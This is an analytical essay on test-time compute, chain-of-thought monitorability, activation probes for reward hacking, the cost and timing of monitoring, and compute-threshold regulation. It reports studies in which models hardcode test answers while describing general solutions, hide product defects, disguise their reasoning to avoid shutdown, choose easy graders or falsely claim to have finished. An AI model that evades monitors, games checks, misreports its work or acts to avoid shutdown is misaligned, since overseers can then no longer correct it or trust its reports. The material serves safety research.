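Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the score is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98 nats. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the score would be zero, and the reasoning would give a monitor no information about the answer beyond what the prompt gives. The full formula also divides by the length of the answer. Training concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the chains of thought, much as training on conditional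 value at risk concentrates on the worst answers.

A second part of the objective penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without it, a model could raise its score by inventing a private code in which an innocent phrase stands for a particular action. No monitor is used in training, so the model has no particular one to learn to evade.

A plain reward for longer reasoning was competitive with this objective at repairing shortened reasoning, so much of the recovery may come simply from writing more. In other tests, length does not explain the gain. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, a monitor read part of a small model's reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. Training with the objective raised the monitor's balanced accuracy from 63.8% to 74.6% (guessing gives 50%), although the reasoning became 11% shorter. Rewarding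 length alone lowered the accuracy to 58.6%.

This is the clearest example of a training objective that becomes more valuable as test-time compute grows. A company saves almost nothing by shortening a few hundred tokens of reasoning but can save a great deal when its agents write billions, so the temptation to shorten grows with the budget. Larger budgets also mean more actions that no person will check, which makes readable reasoning more valuable. Both points are inferences. Anwar and colleagues tested the method on single answers and note that it takes much more compute for agents, because it has to sample and score alternative continuations at many steps. Nobody has yet compared models with and without this training across a range of run lengths.

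### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

A developer might take a shortcut and lower the reward whenever a monitor flags the model's reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty by stopping the bad behaviour or by no longer writing about it, and both earn the same reward.

Anwar and colleagues deliberately trained a small Qwen model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The model cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. Its reasoning often described a general solution while its program contained fixed answers to the tests. After training for monitorability, the model cheated on 26.6% of problems, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those cheats. Undetected cheating fell from 85% of all problems to 17%, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats.

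Concealment can also arise without any penalty on the reasoning. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers, then on others describing a monitor that would have it shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The model began to disguise its reasoning, although the documents contained no examples of this. It denied 55.6% of the defects, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. Training for monitorability cut the denials to 24.5% and raised the share caught to 93.1%.

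Selecting among attempts during use can make a monitor less effective in a similar way, even though no weights change. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its attempts, the monitor catches 90% of the cheats, and cheats always score higher than honest work. Undetected cheats make up 1% of attempts. If the system returns the first attempt that the monitor passes, about 1.1% of its results are cheats. If it makes 100 attempts and returns the highest scorer that the monitor passes, 63% of its results are cheats. A monitor that catches 99% of cheats lowers this to about 10%. A monitor used to filter attempts must therefore be far more accurate as the number of attempts grows.

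Reading the chain of thought may also become less useful as models improve. It works best when a task is too hard to solve without written reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues observe that recent frontier models can do more without such reasoning, which already casts doubt on the method's future. They add that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can omit information when told to. Good monitorability scores under ordinary conditions don't rule out this ability to omit information.

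OpenAI now wants companies to treat monitorability as a condition for further progress. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that it wants the first safety check shared between developers to cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said what score would be enough.

### Detecting reward hacking from internal activity

A model's internal activity offers evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families. They trained one version of each on ordinary instructions, one on examples of reward hacking, and four on mixtures of the two. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal activity down into a small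 number of active features, and trained a simple classifier on those features to tell the ordinary version from the hacking one. The classifier gives a probability at every token.

The average probability generally rose with the share of hacking examples in a model's training, including for the mixtures, which the classifier had never seen. The classifier's outputs also agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. F1 scores on the mixed and hacking versions ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement.

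When only 5% or 10% of the training examples were reward hacks, reasoning before answering raised the hacking signal in Llama and Falcon, compared with answering at once. In Qwen the effect was weak or negative. Versions of the models that weren't trained on reward hacks showed no increase, so reasoning seemed to amplify a tendency that training had created.

The stronger signal may partly reflect the kind of text rather than more hacking, because the classifier averaged over the reasoning in one condition and over the answer in the other. The reasoning was also at most 512 tokens long, a tiny fraction of an agent's run.

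In Llama, the signal was highest early in the reasoning and then declined, whereas in Qwen it rose toward the end. A monitor that samples only the beginning would suit Llama but miss much of the evidence in Qwen.

An agent inclined to cheat can do so only when it has an opportunity. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, put similar fine-tuned models into a text game about household tasks and added actions that let an agent choose an easy grader or falsely claim to have finished. They then tested whether a monitor could predict from each step if the next action would be bad.

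In the Qwen agents, the hacking signal alone was no better than random flagging at finding bad actions in general, including invalid or counterproductive ones. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk found 19.7% of the bad actions. Adding facts about the situation and the model's uncertainty about its next token raised this to 30.6%. Flagging 20% of steps could have found at most about 38%, because more than half of all actions were bad.

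For explicit exploits, by contrast, the hacking signal alone found 68% of them by flagging 20% of steps, and adding more information lowered the figure slightly. But exploits followed only about 2.5% of steps, so around eleven in twelve flags were false alarms. A detector like this is more useful for choosing what to examine closely than as the sole basis for stopping an agent.

### What monitoring costs

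OpenAI combines these methods in stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes activation classifiers that run on every token the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators examine tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the four layers the system had by October: activation probes, a model that reviews what they flag, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond after the automated investigation.

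In August, OpenAI said its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, with large differences between workloads. It required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of the stronger Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total compute the monitoring covers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it now monitors most internal and external uses, including every internal use with tools.

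A 20% overhead reduces capability modestly. With a fixed total budget, the agent gets a sixth less compute, which lowers the success rate by about 0.9 points at the rate AISI measured on FrontierMath (11.7 points for each tenfold increase in tokens). The incentive to shorten reasoning is stronger, since Anwar and colleagues' model cut its reasoning by about two-thirds.

The cost of monitoring a larger run depends on how the monitor reads it. Suppose a run uses $10,000 of inference and $2,000 of monitoring. If the monitor reads each part once, a run ten times larger uses $100,000 of inference and $20,000 of monitoring, so monitoring still costs 20% as much as inference. Ten separate runs of the original size would cost the same in total.

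But suppose the monitor rereads the whole record at regular checks, so that it can connect a late action with an early one. With ten checks in the original run, it reads 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 segments. With 100 checks in the larger run, it reads 5,050. Monitoring would cost about $184,000, almost twice the cost of the work itself. Summaries or selective rereading avoid this growth but risk losing the connection between the early and late actions.

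Human review also grows with the volume of work. If a system raises one alert an hour and each takes half an hour to resolve, reviewing them takes half of one person's time. Ten times as many alerts would keep five people busy around the clock.

Under OpenAI's deadlines, most of the delay comes before the decision to intervene. In August it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring surfacing a problem. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the control system goes down.

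An agent that acts once every ten seconds could take 360 actions in the hour that the two deadlines allow, but only three or four in the final 35 seconds. Stopping the run faster would therefore help little unless the decision to stop also comes sooner. OpenAI has automated that decision for at least one clear breach. Training now runs without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November document.

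That document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research safeguards rely on sandboxes to contain models, and the internal deployment safeguards rely on alignment tests and close monitoring. Other safety-critical industries already use a related practice, the safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that earlier evidence did not cover.

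### What a developer would have to record

Researchers could also use monitoring records, which are checked for misconduct, to test whether optimization pressure is moving from training to use. The basic comparison needs two versions of a model, trained with different objectives, and at least two test-time compute budgets. Researchers would have to measure output quality with an audit that the search cannot use.

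Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old objective gives good results on 40% of tasks with one attempt and 70% with 100 attempts. If a new objective gives 50% and 71%, the choice of objective matters much less at the larger budget, as the strong form of the claim predicts. If the new objective instead gives 38% and 80%, the choice matters more at the larger budget, as the weaker form predicts, and a developer who tested only single attempts would pick the wrong model.

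To make this comparison on real work, the developer has to record each task's budget and the number of attempts, including rejected ones. With 1,000 saved attempts and their scores, the developer can also calculate what best-of-10 or best-of-100 would have returned without running anything again. The record has to include the selection rule, because the output chosen from 100 attempts could be the majority answer, the one with the highest test score or one that the monitor allowed. It should also state whether the selected attempts later became training data, since training on them carries some of the selection pressure into the model's weights.

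The gap between the proxy score and audited quality shows whether extra attempts improve the work or exploit the scorer. Audits are expensive, but the developer only needs to audit a random sample of the winning outputs for each number of attempts. If about 5% of winning outputs exploit the scorer, a sample of roughly 460 estimates that rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence.

Finally, the developer has to record when in a run each violation happens and how many runs were still active at that point. If 1,000 runs produce ten violations in their first hour, and the 100 runs still active in the tenth hour produce five, the count has halved but the rate has risen from 1% to 5%. The remaining runs probably have harder tasks, so the developer should compare early and late conduct on the same tasks before attributing the increase to the length of the run.

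| Quantity | Reported today? |
|---|---|
| Compute budget per task | Yes, in capability tests by AISI and METR |
| Number of attempts, including rejected ones | Partly, in research on repeated sampling and search |
| Selection rule | Yes in research, where the rule is part of the experiment |
| Gap between proxy and audited quality as attempts grow | Partly, in SpecBench and in experiments with a second reward model |
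| Conduct by position in the run | Partly, in the repeated Wordle games and, within short reasoning, by Wilhelm and colleagues |

SpecBench comes closest to combining these records, but only for programming tasks. Companies could collect the same data on real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes monitoring during training and internal deployment among the company's methods, along with simulated deployment and adversarial audits. If OpenAI also recorded the budget, the attempts and the selection rule, it could compare its training objectives at the budgets its agents use.

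## Forecasts: where the computation will go and what follows for training and rules

Until companies publish such comparisons, anyone choosing a training objective for future systems has to rely on forecasts of where the compute will go. Much of the discussion starts from Toby Ord's Forethought essay of February 2025. Ord revised the essay's forecast that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), written for GovAI, a research centre on AI policy.

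### Ord's two scenarios

Ord begins with reports that pre-training runs much larger than GPT-4's had brought only modest practical gains. If developers put their growing compute into deployment instead, trained models would improve slowly, and most new abilities would come from using more compute on each task.

Developers would therefore be able to run fewer copies of a new model at release. The chips used to train a model can also run it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that they can run millions of copies at once. If every task needs 100 times as much inference, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

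The first systems to match human workers would also be expensive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compared a system that costs $1 an hour with one that relies on inference for its abilities and so costs $10,000 an hour. The expensive system might have little effect at first, which would give researchers and governments time to study it.

The amount of time depends on how fast prices fall. MIRI's 2026 analysis, written by its fellow Fernando Ruiloba Portilla and not an official MIRI view, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad benchmark index falls by a median of 73-fold a year. At that rate, a price would drop from $10,000 to $1 in about two years. The estimate is rough. Another averaging method, with one outlying score level left out, gives 27-fold a year, and the same drop would then take almost three years.

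Ord also expects stolen model weights to be worth somewhat less, because the thief would still have to pay for inference. He expects richer users to get better answers. Governments would find it harder to track frontier AI through the largest data centres, he argues, because inference can run in many smaller ones. The October report adds an exception for misuse, because someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information about biological weapons, could get it from more models than before.

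In Ord's other scenario, developers use the extra inference during training, mainly to produce better data for the next model. Outsiders might then know less about the strongest models, and progress could speed up. Ord expects a mixture of the two scenarios.

If the compute goes into deployment, developers need models whose answers remain reliable when selected from many candidates and that behave well over long runs. If it goes into training, the score used to select the training data matters most for alignment.

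### Where the computation goes now

Little public data shows how compute is split between training and inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one unit of training compute to four of inference. That figure is more than a year old and doesn't show how much of the inference went into search or long reasoning, as opposed to ordinary replies. It also depends on whether a company counts the enormous number of attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning as training or inference.

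Reinforcement learning now uses a large amount of compute. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on it as on pre-training for its 2025 model Grok 4, roughly 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute). He thinks the performance gain was small and considers this inconclusive evidence for the deployment scenario. But because much of reinforcement learning is generating attempts, Grok 4 is also an example of inference during training.

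Model sizes are consistent with both scenarios. In MIRI's data, parameter counts roughly halve every 15 months relative to the Chinchilla rule, while developers train on more text than the rule recommends. A small, heavily trained model takes little compute to run, whether it serves customers or generates training data.

Newer models in the same data score higher with the same number of tokens, so developers are still improving what a model can do with a fixed budget. This counts against a pure deployment scenario. The largest budget that still improves scores has generally grown too, but the gain from each extra token shows no consistent trend.

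### How far inference can replace training

The deployment scenario also requires that inference can substitute for training. Ruiloba Portilla estimated this trade-off from public benchmark results. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached a score of 70% with 111,300 output tokens in total, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

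MIRI concludes that using a tenth of the training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute. In its own example, the factor is only about 14 (1.6 million divided by 111,300). On a test of reasoning over long documents, the factor was about 10.

Counting tokens also overstates how much compute the smaller model needs, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both models follow the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the one trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters. Using 14 times as many tokens then takes only about 4.5 times as much compute.

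Under the same assumption, we can estimate when the trade is worthwhile. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about two. The smaller model saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training and uses about 2.3 × 10^17 more each time it takes the test. It could take the whole test about 40 million times before its total compute exceeded the larger model's. A company with hundreds of millions of users may well pass that point, but a group with a few important tasks would not.

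The exchange rate between training compute and test-time compute varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on a customer-service benchmark.

Ord's Forethought essay used almost the same exchange rate as MIRI's analysis, counting each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 10^27 in Ord's best-known example. MIRI's analysis presents its rate as partial evidence against that example, but the disagreement is about whether a model can make use of 10,000 times as many tokens.

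In Ruiloba Portilla's data it could not, since scores levelled off well before that. But the data come from single runs on a few mostly exam-style benchmarks and leave out repeated sampling. On AISI's hacking tasks, by contrast, every model was still improving at 50 million tokens. Better search methods may also raise the plateau. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a technique that repeatedly combines a model's own answers. With it, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched OpenAI's o3-mini.

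### How search returns to the weights

Developers don't have to choose between search and training, because they can train the next model on the results of a search. Ord calls the repeated cycle behind AlphaGo Zero "iterated distillation and amplification", because search amplifies a model's ability and training distils the result into the next model. AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 such cycles, with 25,000 games in each.

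The selection pressure accumulates quickly. Suppose a developer draws ten answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains a new model that reproduces those answers perfectly. A single answer from the new model then scores as high as the best of ten from the original. After two cycles, a single answer matches the best of 100, and after k cycles, the best of 10^k.

Exploits accumulate at the same rate. If the original model exploits a flaw in the scorer once in 10,000 answers, and the scorer ranks exploits above everything else, the share of exploits grows to 0.1% after one cycle, 1% after two, 9.5% after three and 63% after four. The developer has drawn only 40 answers per prompt, but a user now has a 63% chance of getting an exploit from a single answer. With a frozen model, the user would have to draw 10,000 answers to run the same risk.

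The developer could audit the selected answers before training on them. While exploits are rare, each cycle multiplies their share by N, the number of answers drawn, and an audit that removes a fraction c of them multiplies it by 1 - c. The share falls only if

N(1 - c) < 1

With ten answers per prompt, the audit has to remove more than 90% of the exploits, and with 100 it has to remove more than 99%. A developer who increases search in the loop therefore needs a better audit too.

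Real training copies the winners imperfectly, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect but not its likely size. Nobody outside the companies knows how far they have taken this loop with language models. In October 2025, Ord thought it might stall early or need ever larger models, and noted that no developer had visibly succeeded with it. According to MIRI's analysis, cheap inference and small models have since met the preconditions for the loop, but public data can't show whether anyone is running it.

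Some researchers predicted in early 2025 that developers would keep their strongest reasoning models private and use them mainly to produce training data. The first part of that prediction has some support, since most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model.

### Early predictions about safety

Alignment researchers made other specific predictions in January 2025, soon after OpenAI announced o3, and nearly two years later the record is mixed.

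One prediction was that expensive inference would make large groups of AI agents less dangerous. The first human-level systems might cost 1,000 times as much to run as people had expected, so nobody could run millions of them. Yet OpenAI could afford tens of thousands of agents for the ExploitGym test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face together. The incident doesn't refute the prediction, which was about systems with general human-level ability. But it shows that agents can coordinate to cause harm without that ability, and high costs did not prevent the attack.

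Researchers also expected oversight to become easier as more of a model's reasoning appeared in text, if developers kept it in human language. This has partly held up. Longer reasoning helps monitors, but training models to reason briefly removes some of the benefit.

The clearest forecasting error was the hope that the extra reinforcement learning would be fairly safe because it would reward sound steps instead of results alone. OpenAI's training rewarded some break-ins, which a reward for sound steps would have penalised.

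Another prediction was that models would become smaller and therefore easier to steal, but too expensive for most thieves to use. Models have become smaller relative to their training compute. But falling prices have weakened the claim that most thieves couldn't afford to use them, especially for a thief with only a few tasks.

Forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved by only about a year when o1 and o3 appeared, which suggested that inference scaling would not change the pace much. That now looks too cautious because METR's time horizons have since grown much faster, although reinforcement learning and better software may explain much of the change. The prediction about interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, was too vague to test because it said smaller models might be either easier or harder to understand.

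### The "Inference Gap" and the case for keeping thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's law uses 10^26. At the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, identified three weaknesses in this approach:

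- **Threshold decoupling:** a developer can train a model below the threshold and use inference to reach frontier capability.
- **Evaluation staleness:** a test at one inference budget can miss what the model does at a larger one.
- **Reasoning opacity:** auditors can't read hidden reasoning, and visible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The evidence for evaluation staleness is strong, since AISI and others have measured large gains beyond the usual test budgets. The studies of monitoring also support the concern about opacity. The case for threshold decoupling is weaker. Caparelli Piochi's example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. But both models reason at length, so R1 may have done so well with so little training compute because of more efficient training rather than extra inference.

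Ord's view of thresholds softened between his two versions. In February 2025 he wrote that inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training compute, and in October that it could "potentially undermine" such governance. He now argues that regulators shouldn't necessarily abandon thresholds, because the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training compute and can also benefit from extra inference. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion from its benchmark data.

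Training thresholds are also more practical because they apply to a model, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer uses the model. Ord suggests a compromise, with a high threshold for all models and a lower one for models trained to make good use of extra inference. This would cover smaller reasoning models but make the rule more complicated.

Other critics think the EU threshold catches too many models, not too few. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, the experts who led the drafting warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They had designed the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. Both criticisms could be right, because a fixed threshold can cover many ordinary models and still miss a small one that someone runs with a lot of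 compute.

### What the rules say about inference budgets

The EU code of practice covers inference, although *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the existing thresholds as leaving it out. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to meet their legal obligations. Those that do should consider the computing resources available at inference when they assess a model's risks, and may use inference compute as a trigger for new tests. Under the code, evaluators should adapt test-time compute to bring out a model's abilities at least as skillfully as the people who might misuse it, and should have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

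The code gives no figure for "enough", but its comparison with possible attackers suggests giving evaluators at least as much inference as the attackers in a risk scenario could afford. Brown's proposal to state capability thresholds in dollars would make any shortfall visible.

Companies' published practice is less demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers with the code. It records practices such as flexible token limits in tests of hacking ability and results from up to five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Five attempts can understate how likely a model is to succeed when given more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on a task has a 23% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but a 99% chance in 100.

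Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, run dangerous-capability tests at that budget, and keep reasoning records for high-risk uses. But a limit on each call would not cap an agent's total token use. At 100,000 tokens per call, 500 calls use 50 million tokens. The declaration would have to cover the whole task, and a company can't make that declaration for an open-weight model that users run on their own hardware.

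Cloud providers could look for unusual amounts of inference instead. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would stand out, because legitimate customers may also run very large jobs. They consider a spike in compute more informative when a classifier has also warned of dangerous content. Ansari reviews 20 ways to govern inference and finds that 15 use technology that major providers already run, but none would be adequate against a state that deploys the model itself.

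The rules are more specific about inference during training. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) count the compute that developers use to generate private training data, including the data they discard. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on only the best ten, the compute for all 100 still counts.

The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a parent model in distillation. Suppose a developer running the search-then-train loop starts with a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, then uses another 10^24 to generate answers and 3 × 10^24 to train on the selected ones. If the developer continues to train the same model, the total is 12 × 10^24, above the EU threshold. If the developer trains a fresh model on the same answers, the parent's training apparently doesn't count and the total is only 4 × 10^24, although the selection pressure is the same. The guidelines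 also exclude the compute used to train a reward model, even though its scores may determine which answers the next model learns from.

The European Commission's service desk for the AI Act says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in classifying it as a systemic risk. The Commission could therefore regulate a capable agent that falls below the compute threshold, but it would first have to know what the agent can do.

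### Observations that would count against each forecast

These forecasts disagree about things that researchers can measure.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in inference at deployment drives progress (Ord's first scenario) | Better training adds little, and larger budgets keep helping | New models improve mainly at small, fixed budgets |
| Inference during training drives progress (Ord's second scenario) | New models can learn most of what search finds | Single-attempt scores stall after a few cycles, although search still helps |
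| Training thresholds stay useful (MIRI) | Gains from inference level off | Small models match much larger ones with enough sampling or long agent runs |
| Tests at a fixed budget miss important abilities (Caparelli Piochi) | Users can spend more than evaluators, and it helps them | Scores stay flat when evaluators raise the budget |

The existing evidence fits none of the scenarios perfectly. Models have improved at fixed budgets, which counts against the pure form of the deployment scenario, but the newest models also gain from very large budgets on agent tasks. Larger budgets raised scores on AISI's hacking tests but not on its medical benchmark, so the case for larger test budgets depends on the kind of task. The training scenario is the hardest to check because checking it requires single-attempt scores from successive internal models, which only the developers have.

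Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model remains the main constraint, since many impressive systems use frontier models. They agree that governing models still matters, but reply that cheaper inference lets more people reach a dangerous level of capability even if the best systems stay ahead. The objection and the reply could both be right, because training may continue to determine the highest capability in the world while inference determines how many people can reach last year's highest level.

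### Forecasts of misalignment

These forecasts all concern capability or cost, and researchers have far less evidence for forecasting misalignment. Goemans and colleagues say that safety decisions can't yet rely heavily on forecasts, even forecasts of capability. They see the most promise in forecasting gains from inference, because researchers have begun to find regular scaling laws, but those laws predict how well models perform, not how they behave.

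The behavioural data support only weak forecasts. In ImpossibleBench, allowing ten submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate on software repairs from 33% to 38%. If every further tenfold increase added another five points, the rate would reach 48% at 1,000 submissions. If models cheat only on certain tasks, the rate might stay near 38%, and two measurements are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

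A model's behavior also depends on choices that a compute forecast leaves out. Switching to OpenAI's product instructions and software, for example, reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold, a far larger effect than budget alone has had in the experiments so far. A projection from one test's failure rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100, even if its compute forecast was exactly right.

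If the price of a run falls 73-fold a year and users' total spending stays the same, they can buy 73 times as many runs each year as the year before. Developers would then have to cut the failure rate per run by the same factor every year to keep the number of serious failures constant.
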